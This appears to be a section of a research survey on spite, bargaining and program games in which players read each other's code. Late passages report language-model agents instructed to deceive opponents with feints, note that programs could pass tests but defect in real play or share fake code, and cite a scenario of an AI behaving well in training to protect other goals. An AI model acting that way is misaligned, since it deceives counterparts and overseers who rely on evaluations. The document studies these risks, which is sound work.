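Mill and Stäbler also ran an experiment on the effects of spite. Participants decided how much to spend on a lawsuit over 10 tokens, and then how much to ask for in a settlement. If the two sides' requests added up to more than 10, the lawsuit decided the outcome. Participants who scored higher on separate measures of spite spent more on the lawsuit and asked for more in the settlement. Larger requests are more likely to exceed 10 in total, so spiteful pairs should end up in court more often. Mill and Stäbler estimate that more spiteful groups earn less on average.

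### Spite on one side

If only A is spiteful, the width of the settlement range is (c_A + c_B)/(1 + λ_A). As A becomes more spiteful, the range narrows because its lower limit rises towards the most that B will concede, but it doesn't close at any finite λ_A.

For example, suppose λ_A = 2, B has no spite, the sides are equally strong and war costs each of them 0.1. A accepts only shares above 0.533, and B concedes up to 0.6, so B has to give up more than half of the prize to avoid war even though A has only an even chance of winning it. At λ_A = 9, the range shrinks to 0.58–0.6. It disappears only in the limit of pure spite, where A cares only about B's losses.

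Lawsuits show the same pattern. Guha's *Malicious Litigation* models a plaintiff who gets some satisfaction from each dollar the defendant loses. Suppose the plaintiff has a very weak case and would drop it before trial, but only after the defendant has spent $10,000 on a defence. A plaintiff without malice gains nothing from this spending, so any settlement up to $10,000 suits both sides, and equal bargaining power leads to $5,000. If the plaintiff values a dollar of the defendant's losses as much as a dollar of income, the plaintiff will accept no less than $5,000, and Guha's formula gives a settlement of $7,500.

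Malice on both sides can prevent a settlement in Guha's model even when each side knows everything about the other. If the defendant is malicious enough, settlement always fails. In the formula above, by contrast, spite on one side never closes the settlement range by itself. The results differ because Guha's defendant enjoys seeing the plaintiff pay for litigation but gets no satisfaction from a smaller settlement beyond the money saved.

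In Fearon's model, this kind of malice makes B willing to concede only up to p + c_B − λ_B c_A. If war costs each side 0.1, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war closes at λ_B = 2, even if A has no spite. With ordinary spite, by contrast, B values a concession from A at 1 + λ_B times its size, so A can always concede enough to make up for the satisfaction B would get from war.

*Malice in pretrial negotiations* (Guha, 2019) studies parties who also enjoy keeping each other waiting for a resolution. Some of their cases never settle, and the others settle immediately or just before the trial. *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* (Lehmann) describes a similar motive in politics, where some voters want their leader to hunt an attacker down rather than buy it off. The product of the spite weights is therefore a reliable guide only if the sides care about each other's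 final payoffs. If they specifically want each other to suffer through a fight, the product can make peace look easier to reach than it is.

### When the whole prize is not enough

The settlement range can also extend beyond what the sides have to divide. Suppose the sides are equally strong, but war would lower A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. Fighting leaves A with 0.4 on average and B with −0.3. If B surrenders the whole prize instead, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

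If A refuses this surrender and fights, A gives up 0.6 to lower B's payoff by another 0.3. When λ_A is greater than 2, A prefers that trade and will fight rather than accept even the whole prize, although B has no spite and would rather hand it over than fight.

The product of the weights is 0, so the formula still gives a range. At λ_A = 3, it runs from 1.075 to 1.3. B would be willing to concede that much, but the prize is only worth 1. This problem can arise only if war would leave B with less than nothing, that is, if c_B is greater than 1 − p. In that case, the whole prize is not enough for A when

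$$\lambda_A \;>\; \frac{1 - p + c_A}{c_B - (1-p)}.$$

Reading each other's programs can't prevent war when λ_A is above 2. A can always submit a program that attacks regardless of what B's program does, which gives A a utility of 0.4 + 0.3λ_A. B's surrender gives A a utility of 1, and every other division gives it less, so A prefers attacking to any settlement, and every program equilibrium leads to war. This is true even if the sides know everything about each other and can make any promise they like. No available outcome is better for both of them than war, so war is efficient by their own preferences, even though it destroys 0.9, almost as much as the prize is worth.

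Having something else to hand over would help. Fearon notes that states can add money to a deal or link it to other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. At λ_A = 3, B could satisfy A by adding 0.075 to the prize or by destroying 0.1 of its own property, since A values that loss at 0.3. If B has 0.3 to spare, it can always secure peace, as long as A puts some weight on its own payoff.

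### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes have to go to one side or the other. In the example with equal strength and costs of 0.1, each side would rather fight than get nothing, so neither will give way.

A lottery solves this problem in principle. If A wins the lottery with probability x, both sides' expected utilities are the same as if A received a share x, so the settlement range is unchanged. For example, with weights of 0.5, both sides accept a lottery that gives A between a 46.7% and a 53.3% chance of winning.

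Fearon doubts that many issues are truly indivisible. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, but in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. Fearon thinks this would have broken too many conventions to be workable, so the obstacle was political rather than inherent in the throne.

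Powell (2006) argues that the settlement range contains at least one settlement even when the prize is indivisible. Gallop (2016) describes Powell's result as showing that indivisibility is a special case of the commitment problem. The loser of a lottery may not honour the result, as in the dispute over the holy site.

A side that loses the lottery is more tempted to fight anyway if it is spiteful. With equal strength and costs of 0.1, fighting after a loss raises its expected utility by 0.4 if it has no spite, and by 0.7 if its spite weight is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices would remove the temptation by binding both sides before the lottery.

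Lotteries don't help when the whole prize is too little, because no lottery over the prize can give A more than all of it.

### Whether paying a spiteful side rewards it

Since spite raises the smallest share a side will accept, it can also get that side a better deal. Suppose two equally strong sides always settle in the middle of the range, and war costs each of them 0.1. Without spite, they split the prize equally. If only A has a spite weight of 0.5, A gets 0.533. If only B has that weight, A gets 0.467. If both do, they again split the prize equally, but the range is only a third as wide as it was without spite. Each side therefore gets a larger share by being spiteful, whether or not the other side is, but the narrower range increases the risk of war.

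In most models of bargaining by alternating offers, spite can benefit the spiteful player. The sides in these models take turns proposing a division, and both lose from delay. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, find that a player's share rises with its own spite and falls with its opponent's. The player who makes the first offer normally has an advantage, but Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, shows that a malicious opponent can cancel or reverse it. If both players are malicious, the first player may do better or worse than without malice.

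Montero (2008), in *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games*, reaches a different conclusion for players who compete for bargaining partners. Altruism can benefit these players, and neither altruism nor spite affects material payoffs if the players are perfectly patient. Similarly, in Fearon's model with spite, spite raises A's smallest acceptable share by (c_A + c_B)λ_A/(1 + λ_A), so it gains A very little when the two sides' losses from fighting, c_A + c_B, are small.

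If the sides fight, spite can help the stronger side and hurt the weaker one. In Klumpp and Mialon's contest, suppose the weaker side pays twice as much for each unit of effort. Without spite, the stronger side expects a material payoff of 0.444 and the weaker side 0.111. If only the stronger side has a spite weight of 1/9, its material payoff rises to 0.452, because the weaker side responds to the extra aggression by fighting less. If only the weaker side has that weight, its material payoff falls to 0.102, because the stronger side responds by fighting more.

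Klumpp and Mialon conclude that leaders of a stronger group can benefit materially from encouraging a moderate amount of hatred. Leaders may also have domestic reasons to encourage it. In *The Political Economy of Hatred*, Glaeser (2004) argues that politicians spread hateful stories about a group to discredit opponents whose policies would benefit that group. In that case, refusing to reward hatred in negotiations would not remove the motive for spreading it.

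AI training could reward spite in the same way that negotiations do. Macé and colleagues suggest that training might favour a spiteful goal because other agents give way to an agent they believe will accept large losses in a conflict. Each concession would then reinforce the spiteful preference that led to it.

An alternative to paying the spiteful side is to protect its target. Klumpp and Mialon compare fining a hateful player with compensating its victim. As the hatred becomes complete, the fine needed to deter an attack grows without limit, because the attacker cares less and less about its own losses. Compensation only has to cover the victim's losses from the attack. They interpret the American civil rights movement partly in these terms. Violence against peaceful protesters won them sympathy from outsiders, which served as compensation and gave their opponents a reason not to escalate.

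Compensation could also prevent the war that B could not avoid by surrendering. Suppose A has a spite weight of 3 and an outsider promises to cover part of B's losses if A attacks. A promise of 0.1 is just enough to make A willing to accept the whole prize. If the outsider promises to cover the full 0.8, A accepts any share above 0.475, and B concedes at most 0.5 because its losses from fighting would be covered. They can then settle on nearly equal terms, and the outsider pays only if war breaks out.

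## What happens when reading is one-sided, partial or mistaken

In pure conflict, a player who can randomise after the opponent has read its program loses nothing if the reading is one-sided, partial or mistaken. The proof that each player gets exactly its minimax payoff relies on a constant program, which guarantees that payoff whatever the opponent has learned about it. But a player without private randomness can lose badly. In mixed-motive games, cooperation depends on how accurately programs read each other, and spiteful players need greater accuracy to cooperate.

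### Tossing the coin after the reading

In matching pennies, Even loses 1 every time if its program always shows heads and Odd's program can read it. A more complicated rule doesn't help, because Odd's program can run the same calculation, whether Even's moves come from the digits of π or from a random-number generator whose starting value is written in the program. If Even's program instead tosses a coin after Odd's program has finished reading, Odd learns only that heads and tails are equally likely, and Even's expected payoff is 0.

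If Odd can predict the toss correctly with probability r, where r is at least one half, Even's expected payoff is 1 − 2r. If Odd is right 60% of the time, Even loses an average of 0.2 per game.

The loss can be larger in other games. In the earlier game worth 1/7 to Row, Row guarantees an average of 1/7 by playing top with probability 3/7. If Column can see the result of Row's draw, Column answers top with right and bottom with left, and Row's average falls to −11/7 with the same mixture. Row's best option is then to play top every time and lose 1.

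Tennenholtz builds private randomness into the definition of the program game. Each program ends with a DO instruction, which gives a probability for every action. The other program can read these probabilities, but both players then carry out their mixed strategies in parallel, as in an ordinary one-shot game, so neither can react to the other's draw.

The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues output a definite action, so a player who wants to randomise has to do it when choosing a device. Their example of the resulting difficulty is a contest in which a copier wants to wear the same style as a trend setter, the trend setter wants to look different, and either can give up.

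| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can hold the other to an expected payoff of 2 by choosing a style with a fair coin. But the trend setter might toss the coin in advance and submit a device that punishes the copier with style A. If the copier's device can read this, it also chooses style A, and the copier gets 3.

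Visible punishments therefore can't enforce any agreement that gives a player less than 3. For example, a lottery with a one-in-four chance of winning the 10 is worth 2.5 to the copier. The copier would accept it under threat of a hidden punishment but not a visible one. Either punishment can enforce an even lottery, which is worth 5 to each player.

Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a device respond to the lottery the other player proposes but never to the other player's fallback action. They also suggest that tossing a coin in one's head before choosing a device may be easier than building a device that randomises. This works only if the opponent's device can't read the result from the device the player chose.

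### When only one side can read

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that a player who can simulate the other in a zero-sum game gets at least the value v, and that the other gets at most −v. The simulating player can always skip the simulation and play the mixed strategy that secures v. When it skips the simulation in equilibrium, it plays a best reply to the opponent's mixed strategy, which leaves the opponent with at most −v. When it simulates, it learns the opponent's actual move and can choose an even better reply. The two bounds need separate arguments because simulating lowers the simulator's payoff without raising the opponent's, so the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

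In one of the paper's examples, one player picks a whole number and the other tries to guess it, winning 1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. With numbers from 1 to 10, a guesser who can't simulate is right a tenth of the time and loses 0.8 on average. If simulating reduces the guesser's payoff by 0.5, the guesser always simulates and nets 0.5. The other player then loses 1 instead of winning 0.8 on average.

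*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals the probabilities of a program's moves but cannot predict its random choices. In one example, Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, who can simulate it. If the robot chooses each move with probability one third, Alice learns nothing useful. But if Bob picks at random among three robots that each always play a different move, simulating the chosen robot reveals its move and Alice always wins. Choosing a program at random therefore doesn't protect a player unless the program itself randomises.

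Kovařík and colleagues prove that all equilibria of the original game survive when this weaker simulation becomes available, because there is no point in paying to learn a strategy one already expects. In a zero-sum game, it also follows that no equilibrium gives the players any other payoffs:

1. Alice can secure v without simulating.
2. Bob can secure −v by sending a robot that plays his minimax strategy, even if Alice reads its probabilities.
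3. The two payoffs sum to zero, minus whatever Alice spends on simulation.
4. Alice therefore gets exactly v, Bob gets exactly −v, and Alice never pays to simulate.

So private randomness protects a player in pure conflict even if only the opponent can read.

### Hidden draws and trust

When the players have some common interest, the same private randomness can prevent cooperation. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but Bob takes the $100,000 if it defects. Without simulation, Bob would send a robot that defects, so Alice keeps her money and neither gains anything.

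Suppose simulation costs Alice 2 and reveals the robot's actual move. In one equilibrium, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise lends without checking. Alice's expected payoff is 17.6 and Bob's is 20. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that cheap simulation of this kind helps both players in a broad class of trust games.

If the simulation reveals only probabilities, Bob has a reason to make the robot slightly less reliable. Alice will still lend to a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, because the loan is worth 18.8 to her on average. She will also lend at 95% or 90%. Bob can lower the rate to 83.3%, where the loan is worth nothing to Alice on average. But then she can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob has no reason to send a cooperative robot, and Alice again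 keeps the money.

A safer loan can solve this problem. Suppose Alice can also offer a loan that pays each of them 10 if the robot cooperates and costs her only 25 if it defects. Once the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, Alice prefers the safer loan, which is worth less to Bob, so Bob has a reason to keep the rate at 88%. At that rate, the full loan is worth about 5.9 to Alice, more than the simulation costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob still occasionally sends a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes makes the safer loan without simulating, but both make a profit.

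Hidden random draws can also protect cooperation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives another example, in which two partners can start a business that pays each of them 100. One partner keeps their share in an account with a four-letter password. The other could steal it by guessing the password, but a wrong guess means prison. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so guessing isn't worth the risk and the partnership works. If a cheap simulation could predict the password, the first partner would refuse to start the business, and each would miss out on 100. If the simulation revealed only the probability of each password, a randomly chosen one would remain safe.

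The inspection in the earlier territorial dispute caused similar harm, because it revealed country 2's weak point as well as its strength. In both cases, the players would do best if reading revealed whether the other side would keep the agreement but nothing that could be used to attack that side.

### Limited computing power

Private randomness helps only a player who can work out which probabilities to use, and in a large game that calculation may take too long. Suppose Row can't calculate the 3/7 in the game worth 1/7 and mistakenly plays top with probability 1/2. If Column can't read Row's program and plays its own minimax strategy, Row still expects 1/7. If Column can read the program, it plays right every time and Row expects 0.

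The reader's computing power matters too. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a match between DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The second program searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. Against DUPOC the search fails, so the program cooperates. To prove that it will cooperate, DUPOC must show that the search fails, using a proof that fits within the same length limit as the search. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it, despite having read that program's entire source code.

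Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether the weaker kind of simulation would create a better equilibrium for both players, so no known method can do this efficiently for every large game.

### When programs learn only part of the truth

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each actual program produces. Under full transparency, the belief identifies the opponent's program with certainty. If the belief is always the same, it reveals nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

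Programs can have a lot of information about each other and still be unable to cooperate. For example, someone might know a program's author, length and programming language without knowing whether it will cooperate. The paper formalizes this by saying that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, the player could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action.

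If both players have undetectable deviations, programs add no new equilibria with definite actions. For example, suppose Row's and Column's programs both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column can switch to a program that looks the same to Row's program but defects. Row's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so Column gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium.

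In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. If Column can, Column must defect in any equilibrium with definite actions. Row then gets 0 by cooperating and can secure 1 by defecting, so Row defects too. An honest player therefore gains nothing by publishing its program if the other player can hide a defection.

If a player tests a program without reading its source code, the program could behave well on every test input and defect on all others, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game, and the paper compares the problem to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* warns that a player might also share fake source code, or change the code after sharing it, so the opponent would read a different program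 from the one that plays.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues studied cases between full transparency and none by calculating how eight programs would play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator lost 1. The programs were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate how their opponent would treat certain other programs.

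Each program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if those opponents have a total probability of at least α, which the paper calls the caution parameter. At α = 0.8, for example, the total must be at least 80%.

The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits. The researchers blurred the programs' identities in two ways. Programs were easier to confuse in one version if they acted alike against most opponents, and in the other if their source code had a similar structure.

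The researchers listed all the equilibria for 101 transparency levels and nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Blurred by behaviour | Blurred by source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
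| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and identities blurred by behaviour, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. The other thresholds work the same way. Below them, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle between programs and mutually cooperate about a fifth of the time.

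Under full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one, even though mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the thresholds. This is much more encouraging than what Conitzer and Oesterheld report, which is that standard learning algorithms end up at mutual defection in program games. One likely reason is that these populations started with cooperative programs, including DUPOC, which no program in the set can exploit, whereas a learning algorithm has to discover such programs.

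The exact thresholds are less secure than the general pattern. They depend on the assumption that DUPOC can't find certain proofs within its length limit, and whether it can is the open question described above. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. The results also depend on which programs are included. When the researchers added two programs that each defect only against one particular opponent, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%.

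### Mistaking a defector for a cooperator

None of these calculations include spite, which affects the accuracy players need. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two players with spite weight λ each value mutual cooperation at 3(1 − λ) and mutual defection at 1 − λ. A player who cooperates with a defector gets −5λ.

Suppose a player's program cooperates with every opponent it identifies as a cooperator, but a fraction ε of those opponents are really defectors. Suppose also that genuine cooperators would detect the player's own defection and defect in return. Cooperating with the opponents that pass the check is then better than defecting if

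$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 3(1-\lambda) - 5\lambda\varepsilon \;>\; 1-\lambda,$$

which simplifies to

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{2(1-\lambda)}{3+2\lambda}.$$

This limit is the highest acceptable risk from the earlier table: 67% without spite, 25% at λ = 0.5 and about 4% at λ = 0.9.

It falls so quickly because spite reduces the gain from successful cooperation and increases the loss from betrayal. Compared with mutual defection, a player without spite gains 2 from each success and loses 1 from each betrayal by a defector, so one success makes up for two betrayals. At λ = 0.5, the player gains 1 from a success and loses 3 from a betrayal. At λ = 0.9, it gains 0.2 and loses 4.6, so it takes 23 successes to make up for one betrayal.

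The calculation assumes that other players always detect a defector, even though this player sometimes fails to. If everyone reads equally badly, defecting becomes more attractive, because a defector sometimes gets 5 from a cooperator who misreads it. Let f be the probability that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for a cooperator, and let d be the share of defectors in the population. Cooperating conditionally then beats defecting if

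$$(1-d)\,\big[2(1-\lambda) - f(4+\lambda)\big] \;>\; d f (1+4\lambda).$$

The left side is the advantage of conditional cooperation against other conditional cooperators, and the right side is its expected loss to defectors. The next table shows the highest error rate f at which conditional cooperation does at least as well as defection.

| Spite weight λ | Hardly any defectors | Half the population defects |
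|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 2% |

If half the population defects and a check misses 20% of defectors, one check is accurate enough for players without spite. Even if checks failed independently, players with λ = 0.5 would need an opponent to pass two, and players with λ = 0.9 would need three. The failures would probably be correlated, because a program designed to deceive one check may well deceive others like it.

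Mistaking cooperators for defectors is less of a problem. Suppose two conditional cooperators each misread the other with probability g, independently, and that both always recognise real defectors. Each player is then as likely to benefit from a mistake as to suffer from one. Their expected utility is

$$(1-\lambda)(3 - g - g^2),$$

which is higher than the 1 − λ they would get from defecting for every g below 1. At g = 10%, they keep about 95% of the gain from cooperation, whatever their spite weight. Spite therefore makes it more important to detect defectors, but does not make these false alarms any less tolerable on average.

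The effect of spite on caution gives a rough idea of how much transparency spiteful players would need in the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues. With that paper's payoffs, cooperating is worth the risk only if the probability that the opponent will cooperate is above

$$\frac{1+3\lambda}{3+\lambda}.$$

This is one third without spite and rises to 0.5 at λ = 0.2, 0.8 at λ = 0.64 and 0.9 at λ = 0.81. If players set their caution at these levels and identities are blurred by behaviour, the transparency they need is 0.14 at λ = 0.2, 0.48 at λ = 0.64 and 0.66 at λ = 0.81. If identities are blurred by source code instead, they need 0.07, 0.57 and 0.79 at the same values of λ.

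These figures are only approximate, because the simulations used players without spite. But as long as λ is below 1, spite doesn't change how a player ranks the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same pairs of programs are therefore in equilibrium for any given level of caution and transparency, but spite changes how cautious it makes sense to be. Two players with λ = 0.81 would both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but they could safely cooperate only if their programs removed about two thirds to four fifths of their uncertainty about each other.

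## What experiments show about readable programs and spite in AI systems

The results so far describe what players could achieve if they used each other's programs well, and how a given amount of spite would change that. Since 2025, researchers have had language models play program games, so there is now some evidence about how well AI systems use each other's programs. There is much less evidence about how spiteful they are.

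### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

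In the main experiment, agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025, wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds of a game. Before writing the next program, each agent saw the opponent's last program and the results so far. The game was either the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, or the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins of two colours on a grid. In the Coin Game, a player scores 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour.

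The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and others to use deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged how each program related to the opponent's previous one.

The agents' objectives clearly affected their programs. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they made much use of feints, programs written mainly to mislead. Cooperative agents mostly defended themselves against the opponent's last program, sometimes copied it, and rarely tried to exploit it. Agents told only to maximise their score mixed exploitation and defence. After the first stage, only 9.9% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

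Deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if higher-scoring types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over the population.

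This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the agents reached program equilibria in Tennenholtz's sense. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, programs like tit-for-tat can cooperate without reading any code, and the model had probably seen many such programs in its training data. The population analysis also compares only three types of agent, whereas in a program equilibrium no player can do better by switching to any other program. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would be a cleaner test, since the programs would have no history to react to.

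### Strategies written in plain English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short documents in ordinary language. Glass points to a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played randomly. A language model can interpret a description of a strategy much more easily than a program can analyse arbitrary code.

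In Glass's game, a dictator receives 60 points and either keeps them all or splits them equally with a recipient. The dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's strategy document. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategy documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. In the first tournament, each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

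Dictators shared in 55 of the 81 decisions. The winning strategy, Mirror, shares only with recipients that would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth because four of the nine dictators took everything from it, and the strategy that always takes came last. When Mirror met its own copy, its rule allowed either both to share or both to take, and Claude chose sharing.

The scoring explains much of this result. Glass scores v points as ln(1 + v), so receiving 30 points adds 3.43 to the recipient's score, while keeping all 60 points instead of 30 adds only 0.68 to the dictator's. A strategy can therefore share about five times for every share it receives and still break even.

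If players instead valued every point equally, the game would be constant-sum, because each decision only divides 60 points. By the earlier proof, two players who each play both roles once would get 60 points each in every equilibrium, whether or not they could read each other's strategies. Re-scoring Glass's tournament in raw points moves the always-take strategy from last place to third, with 570 points against Mirror's 540.

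Spite also makes sharing less attractive in the original game, because the dictator dislikes the recipient's gain. With the spiteful utility used earlier, a strategy with λ = ½ can share only about 1.6 times for every share it receives without losing utility overall, and a strategy with λ = 1 can share only once.

### Cooperation learned step by step

Modern AI systems usually learn by making many small adjustments to numerical parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model program games between simple learners of this kind. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ and cooperates with probability

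$$p_i = \sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\,\theta_j),$$

where j is the other player and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. When γ is 0, neither player responds at all.

Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row then averages 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so cooperating lowers its payoff by 1.5. Column's cooperation raises Row's average payoff by 3.5, from 0.5 to 4. If Row raises its number slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises a little and Column's rises γ times as much. Row therefore gains if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, that is, if γ is above 3/7.

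In simulations of four games, learners switched towards cooperation close to the threshold that the theory predicts. When they also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, learners that began with a strong response reached cooperation, but those that began with none did not reliably do so. This fits Conitzer and Oesterheld's report that standard learning algorithms end up at mutual defection.

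Todorov and colleagues assume self-interested players, but their formula also works with the spiteful payoffs from the earlier matrix. The threshold becomes

$$\gamma^* = \frac{3+7\lambda}{7+3\lambda}.$$

The threshold rises from 0.43 without spite to 0.76 at λ = 0.5 and 0.96 at λ = 0.9. Very spiteful learners would therefore start moving towards cooperation only if each responded to the other's number almost as strongly as to its own.

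### Pure conflict remains untested

None of these three studies includes a zero-sum game or spiteful players. Even the deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study aimed to raise their own score, and the opponent's score didn't count toward that goal. In Glass's game, a dictator who takes the points always gains from doing so, so the decision can't show whether the dictator also values the recipient's loss.

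We therefore don't know from these experiments whether language models would get their minimax payoffs in matching pennies if they could read each other's programs. In theory, they should break even on average, provided their programs randomise privately. We also don't know whether moderately spiteful agents would find the cooperative equilibria that still exist when λ is below 1.

Simply adding matching pennies to the model of Todorov and colleagues wouldn't test the theorem, because the proof requires that each player can choose a program that ignores the opponent, and this model has no such programs. At a coupling of 1, for example, both players use the same formula, so they show heads with the same probability p. The coins then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so Even has an advantage and Odd can't secure a payoff of 0.

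### How competition can select for spite

Selection usually works against spite in the biological sense, which Morgan and Steiglitz take from W. D. Hamilton. Suppose animals meet in pairs and normally get 10 points each, but a harmful type pays 1 point to destroy 3 of its opponent's. Each type then gets:

| | Harmless opponent | Harmful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless type** | 10 | 7 |
| **Harmful type** | 9 | 6 |

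The harmful type gets 1 point less against either opponent. In a large population where reproduction depends on points, it dies out.

Morgan and Steiglitz's model of local competition compares each animal only with the opponent it has just met. The harmful type beats the harmless type by 9 to 7, so it spreads until every animal is harmful and gets 6 instead of 10. When selection is only partly local, with a spite weight λ between 0 and 1, it favours the harmful type if λ is greater than 1/3.

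AI training can create the same pressure if it keeps whichever agent scores higher in a match. The pressure depends on how many agents compete. Karev describes a result by Hilbe (2011) for populations that compete in random groups of size N. If G is the material payoff matrix, selection acts as if the payoffs were

$$G - \frac{G + G^{T}}{N}.$$

Apart from a scale factor, this is the spiteful matrix with weight λ = 1/(N − 1), so λ is 1 for pairs, 0.5 for groups of three, and 0.11 for groups of ten. In larger groups, an agent that harms one rival also helps all the others. The harmful type above would therefore spread in groups of two or three but not in groups of five. Ranking many agents together should encourage much less spite than pairing them.

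The formula describes which behaviour spreads, not whether an agent would come to want others to lose. Karev lets the degree of spite, λ, evolve and finds that spite disappears in one Prisoner's Dilemma, while in another game no single level of spite takes over. But the first result follows from the model's use of the spiteful utility as the growth rate. Two defectors who each get a material payoff of 1 grow at a rate of 1 − λ, so less spiteful populations grow faster.

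### How training could produce a spiteful goal

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which a system could acquire a preference for harming others:

- Concessions from other agents may reinforce a willingness to fight, as described earlier.
- If training selects the agent with the highest score, harming rivals directly improves an agent's chances.
- A system that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing by it.
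- A system may apply a useful lesson too widely, for example by turning punishment that deters others into a desire for revenge.

Training may also fail to correct excessive punishment. If agents cooperate because any defection would trigger permanent retaliation, the retaliation never happens during training, so they don't learn that a milder punishment would have been enough.

Some proposed remedies are simple. Developers could select agents by their own scores instead of their rank, replace zero-sum training games with others that teach the same skills, and remove examples of pointless retaliation from the data. Recognising spite is harder, because developers will sometimes want systems to punish uncooperative behaviour.

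Macé and colleagues expect these measures to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. This is also when it is least clear that developers can influence its goals at all. If a system's final goals depend heavily on what it learns early in training, developers must predict which tendencies will appear and how they will turn into lasting goals. If early training matters little, developers could still choose a training objective that doesn't reward spite, but this helps only if the system adopts something like that objective rather than behaving well during training to protect other goals.

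### What language models choose without a competitive prompt

Psychologists often measure attitudes to other people's payoffs with a test called Social Value Orientation. Each participant makes six choices about how to divide points between themselves and someone else, and researchers convert the answers into an angle. A high angle means the participant cares about the other person's points, and psychologists call anyone below about −12° competitive.

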